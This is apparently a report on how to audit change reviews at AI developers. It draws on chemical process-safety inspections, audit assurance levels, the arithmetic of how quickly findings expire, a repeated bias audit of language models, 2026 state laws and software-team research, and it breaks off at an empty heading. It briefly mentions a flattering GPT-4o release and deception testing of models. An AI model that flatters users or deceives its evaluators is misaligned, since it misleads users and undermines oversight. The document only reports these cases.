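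An assessment can also be on time and still be worthless. BP's team reviewed the double-wide trailer at Texas City before contractors moved in, but measured its distance from the wrong building. To detect such failures, the auditor needs to judge the content of the assessments. A specialist could take a few changes, list the hazards of each without seeing the developer's assessment, and compare the two lists. The specialist could also rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether they give the same results.

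Some late assessments are legitimate, such as those for emergency changes, as long as they are recorded as late. A backdated record is a much more serious finding than one marked late, because it gives the auditor reason to doubt all the other records.

### Interviews

OSHA's inspectors interviewed operators, maintenance workers and contractors as well as managers. They asked whether staff really used the change procedure and whether people were trained in a change before start-up. At an AI developer, the people to interview would be the engineers who release changes, the staff on call at night and any contractors who can alter the live system.

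An auditor learns more by asking an engineer to demonstrate how they would release an urgent fix than by asking whether they follow the procedure, because the answer to the second question is nearly always yes. The engineer may openly show the auditor a shortcut around the review, because the whole team uses it. The auditor can then search the logs for other changes that skipped it the same way.

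An auditor can also test an assessment by interviewing people separately. If the named assessor can't explain what worried them about the change, or remembers only signing it, the assessment probably overstates how much review took place.

### Grading the findings

OSHA's inspectors recorded a yes or a no for each requirement, and normally treated every violation as serious. Internal auditors usually grade their findings. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of a finding rated "medium", in which an AI developer deletes parts of its incident logs before investigators can use them. The audit report describes the problem and its likely effect, recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer (for example 90 days), and records management's response and who is responsible for the fix. The auditors later ask for evidence that the fix is in place.

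The grade should depend mainly on how much harm the unreviewed changes could have caused. Suppose that 17 of the 20 changes without records altered the wording of help pages, two adjusted server settings and one raised the blocking threshold of the chemistry filter. The filter change alone could justify the most serious grade, even though 95% of all changes had a record.

The remedy depends on the cause. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. If all 20 changes came from a team whose release tool doesn't require a change record, the design is at fault and the developer should fix the tool. If they came from 20 different teams that ignored a clear instruction, the developer has a problem with discipline or workload, and a new tool may not solve it.

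### Access and secrecy

An auditor needs access to the developer's internal systems to test whether changes were reviewed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable, expected the second by mid-2026, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 if developers and others invested heavily.

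| Level | Duration and cost | Typical access | Could find | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Obvious failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
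| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

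A level 1 audit isn't enough to test change reviews, because the auditors largely take the company's word and concentrate on one system. Level 2 is a better fit, but if the developer chooses which logs to sample, the auditor can't use the sampling formula and may not find the 20 missing records. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs as one safeguard against selective disclosure at the highest levels. It takes little enough work that auditors should insist on it at level 2 as well, choosing the samples themselves from the full list of changes.

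A random sample can't reveal a change that the developer kept out of every log. To find one, auditors need evidence that is harder to suppress, such as an account of how the developer used its computing power. If the training-run register explains only 90% of the chip time used in a quarter, someone has to explain the other 10%. Brundage and colleagues say such accounting is technically difficult, and they expect auditors to accept the developer's figures in lower-level audits.

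Developers have good reasons to limit access, because leaked weights or a leaked test for dangerous chemistry could do more harm than the unreviewed change the auditor is looking for. But much of a change audit needs only dates, names, version numbers and fingerprints, and an auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm which weights staff tested without seeing them.

Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access they need. General auditors would read policies and minutes on ordinary company systems, while technical specialists would examine weights and security logs in a clean room, an environment with no outside connection and no way to export data. Access can also be limited in time and volume. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models in 2025.

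Some ways of protecting secrets leave the auditor too dependent on the company. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk mainly by relying on the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions, and did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself. This keeps secrets safe, but an auditor can't use it to establish whether a change record is genuine. The American process safety rule, by contrast, requires employers to give compliance auditors all necessary information, even if it may be a trade secret.

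If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. In a change audit, this could mean counting a change as unreviewed if the developer won't show the record of that change.

### Who is qualified

OSHA required the leaders of its comprehensive inspections to have chemical industry experience and specialist training. During complaint inspections, it let inspectors with less training examine some parts of the rule, such as emergency planning and contractors, but not management of change. Any inspector can check whether a form is signed, but judging whether the assessment makes sense requires knowledge of the process.

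An audit of an AI developer could divide the work the same way. A general auditor can compare dates and approvals, while a specialist judges whether 3,000 test questions were suitable for testing a new filter. Few people have that expertise, and many of them hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company and that others on the team disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, they could work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead.

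Internal auditors know the systems better and can see more of them, but they may be checking controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. This seems sensible for change reviews, provided the outsiders choose their own samples.

### What software can check

Many of these comparisons don't need a sample at all. A program can go through all 400 entries in the deployment log and report:

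- changes with no record, or with an approval dated after the release;
- approvals by the person who made the change, or by somebody without the authority;
- live files whose fingerprints differ from the approved version;
- temporary changes past their end dates;
- models released before their evaluations had finished.

In the example, such a program would find all 20 missing records in seconds and could run every day. This is a great advantage over a paper system, where Laughland notes that records often get lost as they pass from office to office. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need judgement.

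The program relies on a complete log and honest labels. It can show that an authorised person approved a change, and when, but not whether that person understood it. It would probably have found little wrong with the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, because staff had run the tests that OpenAI required.

A language model could read all 380 assessments and flag those that repeat the same paragraph or never mention a relevant hazard. This may be a good way to choose records for a person to read. The models in Zhu's study had mixed results, so a model is probably less reliable for making the final judgement.

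Software also lets an auditor test a control directly. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that unauthorised people can't start retraining a model, and to introduce artificial deviations to see whether the monitoring detects them. To test change reviews, an auditor could ask an engineer to try to release a harmless, unapproved edit, such as an extra space in a system prompt. If the edit goes live, the auditor has found a gap that records of past changes might not show. If the system blocks it, the auditor knows only that this engineer couldn't release it that way on that day.

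## How long an audit finding stays valid

A developer keeps changing its models while the auditor writes the report. How long the report stays useful depends on what the auditor found and how often the developer makes material changes, meaning changes large enough to undermine an earlier finding.

### Findings about a model and about a process

Suppose an auditor visits a developer in January and reports that its current model is safe enough, given the filters and tools around it. The auditor also reports that the developer assesses changes before making them.

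In February the developer releases a new model. The finding about the old model may still be true, but customers now use a model the auditor never examined. The finding about the process still holds, and it gives some reason to believe staff assessed the new model too. In March the developer switches to a release tool that doesn't require a change record. No model has changed, but the process finding is now out of date.

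A process finding can also go out of date even if no tool or written rule changes. Staff may start skipping reviews because a launch is late, or because the manager who insisted on them has left. Gomez and colleagues note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. If a company doubles in size between two audits, at least half the staff at the second audit joined after the first.

Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, partly because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, should last longest. But readers may learn little about the product from a lasting finding. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Similarly, an AI developer can assess every change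 on time and still misjudge one.

The wording of a finding affects how long it stays valid. "Staff had assessed all 59 of the changes sampled from October to December" will always be true. The inference that they are still doing so will expire, and the auditor should state what it depends on.

### The arithmetic of expiry

One material change a month is a rough assumption for a developer, since the leading companies release models more often but not every release is material. At that rate, a developer audited on the three-year cycle of the American process safety rule would make up to 36 material changes between audits. Someone who consulted the audit report on a random day would do so after 18 of them, on average. With yearly audits, the figures are 12 and 6.

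Now suppose that each change has a 10% chance of making a finding about the model untrue, and that the changes are independent of one another. The chance that the finding is still true after *n* changes is

0.9ⁿ.

After 12 changes, this is 28%. The table's last column shows how much of the year, on average, the finding would be true, assuming each change falls mid-month and every audit starts again with a correct finding.

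| Time between audits | Changes before the next audit | Average on a random day | Chance that the finding lasts until the next audit | Months per year in which it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 1.5 | 73% | 10.3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 53% | 8.9 |
| 1 year | 12 | 6 | 28% | 6.8 |
| 3 years | 36 | 18 | 2% | 3.1 |

Auditing yearly instead of every three years triples the number of audits and keeps the finding valid for 3.7 more months a year. Moving from yearly to quarterly audits quadruples the number of audits and adds another 3.5 months. Even with quarterly audits, the finding would be wrong for nearly two months a year, without anyone knowing when.

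The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure, and the results depend heavily on it. If each change had a 2% chance of ending the finding, the finding would have a 78% chance of lasting through 12 changes. If each change had a 30% chance of ending it, its chance of lasting that long would be just over 1%.

The changes are also unlikely to be independent, because the same team usually makes them with the same training methods and tests. The chance that a change ends the finding therefore depends on how sound those methods are. Suppose that chance is either 2% or 18% per change, and each is equally likely. The average is still 10%, but the chance that the finding lasts through 12 changes rises from 28% to 44%. On the other hand, small effects add up. The twelfth change alters a model that already differs from the one the auditor examined, so it may be more likely than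 the first to end the finding. The 28% could therefore be too low or too high.

Fewer changes can invalidate a process finding, because it depends only on the procedure, the tools that enforce it and the people who run it. If two such changes happen each year, and each has the same 10% chance of invalidating the finding, it has an 81% chance of lasting one year and a 53% chance of lasting three. This advantage mostly disappears if the auditor ties the finding to the exact text of a safety framework. At ten versions a year, roughly Anthropic's pace for part of 2026, the finding would have a 35% chance of lasting a year.

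### What happened to one audit after a year

Facchini provides the best direct evidence of how well an audit result holds up over time, although the evidence concerns bias and was gathered with a paying customer's access to the models. Facchini ran the same audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Facchini used 216 founder profiles, which varied gender, origin and university, and submitted each one 25 times in every run. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and their counterparts were Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The prompts used in September 2025 and September 2026 were identical character for character, so they can't explain any difference in the answers.

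By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four original models, and the platform hosting a third had withdrawn it from the service Facchini was using. The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It no longer gave extra money to founders with French names.

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, which allowed for the number of comparisons and the study's use of only 36 names. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence about any particular bias. When Facchini reran GPT-4.1 five weeks later, the elite preference was 0.38, almost the same as in September, which makes random variation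 between runs a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

Results for newer models sometimes moved much faster. The elite preference of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in those five weeks, though the model's name did not change. Facchini repeated each run only once, so this could be a real change or ordinary variation. The preference of GPT-5.6 Sol fell by half over the same period, but it had moved almost as much from the first half of a single run to the second. An audit of a model that unstable may need several runs to give a reliable result even for the day of the test.

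Repeating last year's test on this year's model can miss a problem that now appears in a different measure. DeepSeek's replacement model is the most useful case for an auditor. Among funded founders, the 2025 model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the others. For its successor the gap was only €9,403, so an auditor who repeated just that measurement would have reported a large improvement. But elite founders' advantage in funding rates had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

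A bias towards founders from elite universities did last, appearing in every model and in all 16 runs of the original pitch over 13 months. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares this bias, probably because developers train them on similar data, but that audit evidence applies to only one model and expires with it. It would be a mistake to assume that safeguards also carry over between models, because similar training data is no reason to expect a working filter in every new model.

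Facchini also read the providers' public documents and found that no contract promised a stable model. Stated notice periods for retiring a standard model ranged from none to six months. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave three months' notice when its policy called for six. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the old name continued to work. Google announced this in a changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service on 1 July with a new safety filter and the same weights, so a test of the weights alone would have found no difference.

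The study is limited because the 2025 responses carry no record of which model produced them, Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and one person classified the documents with help from a language model. An auditor inside a developer is better placed than Facchini was, because the deployment log should show when the model changed. But Facchini's advice to repeat an audit after a change, not at a fixed interval, applies to internal auditors too. Some current rules use a fixed interval instead. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, even if the tool changes during that time.

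### Matching the audit to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, safety culture and the rules for approving a release. A training run, a release, a round of post-training or an incident would prompt a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, including settings and the model's behaviour in use.

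Under this scheme, auditors examine the written change procedure every year. After a major release, reviewers check whether staff followed the procedure, and software can check every day whether each change has an approval.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

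AI models change far more often than airlines' maintenance arrangements, so a certificate that lapses at every release could be suspended much of the time. If releases come *C* days apart and each review takes *R* days, the certificate is valid for a share 1 − *R*/*C* of the time. With 22 days between releases and a ten-day review, that is 55%. If the review takes 22 days or longer, the certificate is never valid. Customers would soon ignore a certificate that was usually suspended.

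Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger recertification. Financial auditors have working thresholds for a material error in a company's accounts, but they have no equivalent for a model that has become slightly better at biology. A developer that would lose its certificate over a major change has a reason to describe its changes as minor, which makes it more important for auditors to check a sample of the changes it calls minor.

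A certificate can avoid lapsing all the time if it separates the model finding from the process finding. A new model would end only the finding about the old model. The process finding could have its own conditions, for example that:

- the release tool still refuses any change without an approved record;
- everyone who approves high-risk changes is on the list of qualified people;
- no more than 2% of changes in a month use the emergency route;
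- nobody has rewritten the screening criteria since the audit.

Software can check most of these conditions daily. If the share of emergency changes jumped to 9%, the auditor would examine those changes and decide whether the finding still held. A new model would not affect the finding unless the developer had bypassed the procedure to release it.

Gomez and colleagues report that auditors across industries typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Formal audits at shorter intervals are rare even in hazardous industries, because preparation, fieldwork and reporting often take several weeks. For internal audits at AI developers, Gomez and colleagues recommend a yearly baseline, with quarterly or six-monthly audits only for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident.

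An unscheduled review of one urgent topic is faster, taking six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance. A company that releases a model every 22 days would typically release about two more before the review was finished. Such a review is therefore better suited to examining a fault in the process, such as a deployment without the required approval, than to assessing the safety of a particular model.

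| Approach | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Weak procedures; a habit of skipping reviews | Failures that do their harm before the next visit | Several weeks of interviews, documents and reporting |
| Audit every three or six months | Failures that might otherwise continue for most of a year | Faults that arise soon after a visit | The same work two to four times a year |
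| Review after an event | Problems with a major release or incident | Changes that nobody recognised as an event | Six to eight weeks for a limited review; distraction for busy staff |
| Continuous checks | Missing approvals; altered settings; unusual outputs | Poor judgement; changes outside the logs | Engineering work; protecting sensitive data; auditing the checks themselves |
| Lapse after a material change | Reliance on outdated findings | Material changes that the developer calls minor | Repeated reviews; periods without a valid finding |

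A yearly audit can check change reviews from the whole year, because the auditor can sample the full deployment log and not just the week of the visit. But if staff stop reviewing changes on a random date, a yearly auditor arrives six months later on average, and a quarterly auditor about six weeks later. Comparing the log with the approvals every day would reveal the missing records the next morning. The best value probably comes from combining these daily checks with a yearly audit that also tests whether the checks work, and an extra review whenever the developer alters the change procedure itself.

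The audit plan needs updating too. Internal auditing standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. A year can be too long, as an example from Gomez and colleagues shows. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it had reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. An audit plan written in July would probably have given too little attention to how the company reviewed changes to its cyber safeguards.

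### Laws and pledges in December 2026

No law yet in force in the United States requires an AI developer to have an independent audit of its change reviews. Illinois comes closest, with a law that will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California and New York, the other two states with comparable laws, don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

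The law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. Skadden says the auditor assesses the developer's compliance with the Illinois Act and its internal controls for compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a narrower audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance", which doesn't by itself specify how far the auditor should examine internal controls.

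A change review is an internal control in the ordinary sense, so on Skadden's reading of the Act, an auditor could examine it where it helps the developer comply. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. To check compliance, an auditor would have to look at how the developer screens modifications to decide which are substantial. The auditor would have less reason to look at a routine filter update, unless the developer has promised in its framework to review such updates. The Illinois Act therefore covers part of the change process, but how much will depend on the auditors and on what each developer promises in its framework.

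Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and that auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. If audits were annual and a developer made one material change a month, the latest report would be six changes old on average when someone consulted it, and older if the audit itself took months.

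The Illinois Act also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, which may help between audits. Developers must update the employee monthly and send directors quarterly summaries. An engineer who saw colleagues skipping reviews in February could report it without waiting for the auditor.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, makes audits easier to obtain but doesn't require any developer to have one, or to repeat one after a change. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. That could include a change review, since California requires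 large developers to explain how they decide when a modification is substantial.

SB 813 could make the age of an audit matter in court. If someone claims that the development, modification or use of an AI system harmed them, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Suppose a developer passes an audit in March, loosens a filter in June, and is sued over an answer given in July. The developer could present the March audit, and the claimant could reply that it didn't cover the June change. A sound record of that change would help the developer more than the March certificate.

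The governor signed AB 1405 at the same time. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These are rules about who may audit, so they don't determine whether an auditor looks at change reviews.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An external auditor of internal controls could reasonably examine change reviews, but the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that keeps them out of the audit.

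The pledges to embed evaluators could do the most to keep audit findings current. On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works at the company every day could see a change before it took effect, whereas a yearly auditor reads about it months later. But the pledges will cover change reviews only if evaluators can read the deployment log and the change records, because an evaluator with access only to finished models could test the products but not audit the process. People who work beside the same engineers for months may grow reluctant to criticise them, so the companies should rotate the evaluators.

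### Urgent fixes

More frequent auditing could delay the work it is meant to protect. Suppose monitoring shows at 2 am that a filter is letting through dangerous requests in Portuguese. Every hour an engineer spends on paperwork instead of fixing the filter is another hour in which those requests get through. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that unscheduled reviews can burden teams already handling an incident, and that too many audits lead to "assurance fatigue".

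Much of this objection applies to approval more than to auditing. The engineer needs a qualified colleague to approve the fix through the emergency route, which might take 15 minutes, but doesn't need the auditor's permission. The auditor can see the change in the log the next day and later check that the fuller review took place. An auditor who had to consent to each fix would slow the work down and become partly responsible for decisions they are supposed to judge.

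Automatic lapsing is a more serious problem. If repairing a filter would suspend a certificate that customers require, the developer has a commercial reason to delay the repair until after a big sale. A pre-approved range for filter updates would avoid this in routine cases. For other urgent fixes, the certificate could remain provisionally valid for 14 days if the change only tightens a safeguard. The auditor should check that every change made under this exception met that condition, since a new filter that blocks Portuguese requests might miss Spanish ones that the old filter caught.

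Audits unavoidably take some staff time. If an engineer spends an hour explaining each of 59 sampled changes, a quarterly sample takes 236 hours a year. That is little for a large company, but much of it may fall on the few specialists who also respond to incidents. Gomez and colleagues expect continuous auditing to reduce this burden, because software can supply the logs without anyone asking for them. They give reasons but no measurements, so how much time this would save is uncertain. Auditors can also postpone interviews until staff have contained an incident, as long as the developer preserves the logs.

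## Whether auditing change reviews reduces accidents

Audits are worth the staff time they take only if they make accidents less likely. For that to happen, unreviewed changes must contribute to accidents, good reviews must prevent some of those accidents, and audits must make reviews better. There is good evidence that mishandled changes contribute to accidents, less evidence that reviews prevent them, and very little that audits improve reviews.

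### How often accidents involve a change

Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari (2013), in *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?*, wrote that an unnamed study had traced 80% of all large-scale incidents to failures in managing change. Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, repeated the figure, citing Gambetti and colleagues, but got a far lower one from their own count.

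Piong and colleagues screened more than 1,000 accidents from American, European, Japanese and German databases and kept 630 that involved process safety management. Most accidents have several causes, and change management accounted for 149 of the 1,633 causes recorded, or 9.1%. The paper also describes this as 9.1% of accidents, but if each accident counted only once under change management, 149 of the 630, or 24%, involved a change failure.

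Counts based on long investigations tend to be higher. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 68 completed CSB investigations and found problems with process changes in 34% of them. The average incident had five kinds of problem, so a change failure was seldom the only one. The CSB mostly investigates severe accidents, which may not be typical.

*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 more recent American releases that the CSB had summarised but not fully investigated. Change management was not among the most frequent of its 18 contributing factors, nor among the nine leading factors in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021). The Dutch study *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites* (Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues, 2025) counted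 barriers, which are controls meant to keep a process within safe limits, so its 14% is not a share of incidents.

| Study | Cases | Change management |
|---|---|---|
| Baybutt | 68 US investigations | An issue in 34% of incidents |
| Piong and colleagues | 630 accidents in several countries, 1990–2015 | 9.1% of recorded causes; up to 24% of accidents |
| Manuel and colleagues | 375 Dutch incidents, 2004–2023 | Linked to 14% of first-line barriers |
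| Wang and colleagues | 79 incidents at US chemical manufacturers, 2010–2019 | Not among the nine leading factors |
| Al-Douri and colleagues | 81 US releases, 2020–2025 | Not among the most frequent factors |
| Laughland | 891 European reports, 1979–2017 | Explicit in 4 reports (0.4%) |

The lowest figure comes from Laughland, who searched the European accident database and found only four accidents in 38 years that had involved a change failure. He had tried a wide range of search words and read more than 100 entries individually, but he still found the number hard to believe, and he considered the database's entries very poor.

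A separate analysis of the same database supports him. *Underlying Causes and Level of Learning from Accidents* (2010) reports that a more systematic method found up to three times as many underlying causes as the original reports gave. But tripling Laughland's four gives only 12, so missed underlying causes don't explain the whole gap. Some reports probably describe a change without calling it one.

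Manuel and colleagues describe a case of this. A Dutch plant gradually increased the flow of oleum, a very corrosive form of sulphuric acid, through a steel pipe. The faster flow became turbulent and wore away the steel's protective layer. The pipe leaked 250 kg of oleum, and almost 1,700 workers had to take shelter. Nobody had put the higher flow through the change procedure. The site had had a similar leak five years earlier, but nobody had recognised that the change in flow caused it. Anyone who coded that first leak at the time would probably have entered it as corrosion.

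The counts are good evidence that mishandled changes contribute to a substantial minority of serious accidents, though the size of that minority depends heavily on how closely somebody investigated. They don't show how much more dangerous a change becomes if nobody reviews it, because the databases leave out all the changes that caused no accident. Suppose that 5% of a plant's changes skip review and that these cause 20% of its change-related accidents. The risk per unreviewed change, relative to a reviewed one, is

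(0.20 / 0.05) / (0.80 / 0.95) = 4.75.

If half of all changes skip review and cause 20% of the accidents, the same calculation gives 0.25, and the unreviewed changes are safer. That could easily happen if staff send all the risky changes for review. Gambetti and colleagues mention an estimate that 1,000 work orders contain 50 to 100 changes needing review, five to ten of them potentially high-risk, but give no source for that either.

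### Whether reviews prevent accidents

Most of the evidence that reviews work is expert opinion about past accidents, such as Turney's judgement on Flixborough and the CSB's on Anacortes. Their opinions are persuasive because each identified a specific calculation that a reviewer could have made. But they already knew which calculation mattered, whereas a review team would have had to pick it out from many possible concerns.

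Investigators also have to decide when to stop looking for causes. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, list three common stopping points: the information runs out, a familiar abnormal event seems a reasonable explanation, or a cure is available. A missing change review is a familiar failing with an obvious cure, so investigators may stop there without asking whether reviewers would have noticed the hazard.

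Baybutt's figures allow a rough comparison between plants that had to review their changes and plants that didn't. The American process safety rule covered 28 of his 68 incidents, and changes were an issue in 39% of those. For the other 40, the figure works out at about 30%. If the legal duty to review changes were very effective, the covered plants should have the lower percentage. But the rule applies to more dangerous processes, and investigators can compare a covered plant's conduct with a written requirement. The difference also amounts to only three or four incidents, so it is weak evidence either way.

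Baybutt found deficiencies in the hazard analysis in every case where a plant had done one. This shows that a completed assessment can miss the hazard that matters, but it does not show how often, because plants whose analysis worked had no accident for the CSB to investigate. A review that stops a dangerous change does not appear in an accident database, and nobody can know what harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it.

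It is still reasonable to believe that good reviews prevent some accidents, because a review fairly reliably gets somebody to do the necessary calculation. No one knows what share of accidents these reviews prevent. The case is weaker for AI models, because reviewers have to rely on tests instead of calculation.

### Inspections, citations and paperwork

The largest body of data on outside checks of change reviews comes from OSHA's programme of inspections at American refineries from 2007 to 2011, after the Texas City explosion. Laughland reports that each inspection typically took about 1,000 hours. Inspectors issued 1,017 citations, of which 92 (9%) were for management of change. Of those 92, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a change procedure, which OSHA had made compulsory 15 years earlier.

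The inspectors clearly found real failings, but a citation records a breach of the rule rather than an accident, and a breach may or may not have put anyone in danger. The figures are also totals for the whole programme rather than counts for the same refineries before and after a visit, so they can't show whether the refineries improved.

Plant Engineering's *More than just a safety program* credits the programme with reducing catastrophic incidents and deaths. That may be true, but showing it would require comparing the inspected refineries with similar ones that OSHA did not inspect.

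The number of citations also depends on the inspectors. Wang and colleagues found that the average OSHA inspection of a chemical manufacturer produced 3.5 citations in 2010 and 2.5 after 2014. They treat this as a sign of better performance, but also suggest that OSHA's funding and how it selected sites may have affected the data. Change management was among the five most cited parts of the process safety rule in their data, but in inspections involving fatalities, training took its place in the top five. This could mean that many change violations are minor, though there are too few fatal cases to be sure.

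An audit can improve change reviews only if managers act on its findings, and some refineries had already had audits that made little difference. OSHA issued 41 citations for failures in the compliance audits that the rule requires. *OSHA Refinery and Pilot Chemical NEP Lessons Learned* (2013), a summary by the consultancy Primatech, lists deficiencies that compliance audits had identified but nobody had addressed. BP's auditors had also reported overdue actions at Texas City a year before the explosion.

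Laughland mentions one company whose count of incomplete change reviews fell from 120 to zero in 2007. He takes the example from a guide by the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, which presents it as a success for performance indicators. The drop doesn't show that the company became safer, though it may well have. Staff can also reach zero by signing off records without reading them or by opening fewer records, and the count leaves out any change that nobody entered in the system.

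Gambetti and colleagues suggest many indicators, including a better one, the ratio of undocumented changes to changes that went through the system. This ratio is harder to improve by tidying the files, because someone has to look for the undocumented changes. A company that starts looking properly will probably see the ratio rise at first, and managers should not treat that as a decline in safety.

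The evidence that inspections reduce ordinary workplace injuries is firmer. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989) used data on 6,842 American manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985 and predicted that a 10% increase in inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. However, a regulator carried out those inspections and imposed the penalties, and most of the accidents would have been ordinary ones such as falls and cuts. An internal auditor who reads change records lacks a regulator's power to penalize and is trying to prevent a different kind of accident.

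### Approval in software teams

Research on software teams is closer to an AI developer's daily work. The best-known research comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a programme now part of Google that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) analyses more than 23,000 survey responses collected from over 2,000 organisations from 2014 to 2017.

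Respondents to the surveys reported how their team's changes were approved before going live. Some teams needed a manager or a change advisory board (a committee outside the team) to approve every change. Others needed this only for high-risk changes, relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process. Respondents also reported how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed, meaning that the change degraded the service and needed a repair or a rollback.

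Teams that needed outside approval released less often, took longer to make changes and recovered from failures more slowly, but their changes failed about as often as other teams'. DORA's 2019 report likewise found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failures.

The surveys have considerable weaknesses. The researchers recruited respondents largely through mailing lists and social media, so the sample may not represent the industry. One person usually answered for a team and estimated its failure rate without checking logs. The results are also correlations. A bank with fragile old software has good reason to set up an approval board, and may have an average failure rate only because the board stops some of the worst changes. Or it may have set up the board after a bad outage, in which case failures led to the approval process.

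Still, the findings are a good reason to doubt a rule that every AI change needs outside sign-off. A company with a hundred developers might send 4,400 changes a month to the approver. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,100 hours of work, enough for about seven full-time reviewers, and 15 minutes is rarely enough to understand somebody else's code. Teams would probably respond by bundling many small changes into a few large ones, which are harder to assess and to diagnose when something breaks. The rule would also delay safety fixes, such as repairs to a filter that lets through content it should block.

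The surveys are weaker evidence against outside approval of a few dangerous changes. They measured outages and rollbacks, not whether a model had become able to assist a cyberattack, and a colleague who is good at spotting coding errors may know nothing about that. The "outside" approval usually came from someone outside the team but within the same company. The results also don't count against audits done after a change. It seems sensible for colleagues to review ordinary changes and for specialists outside the team to approve new models, new tools and looser safeguards.

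### Why better evidence is scarce

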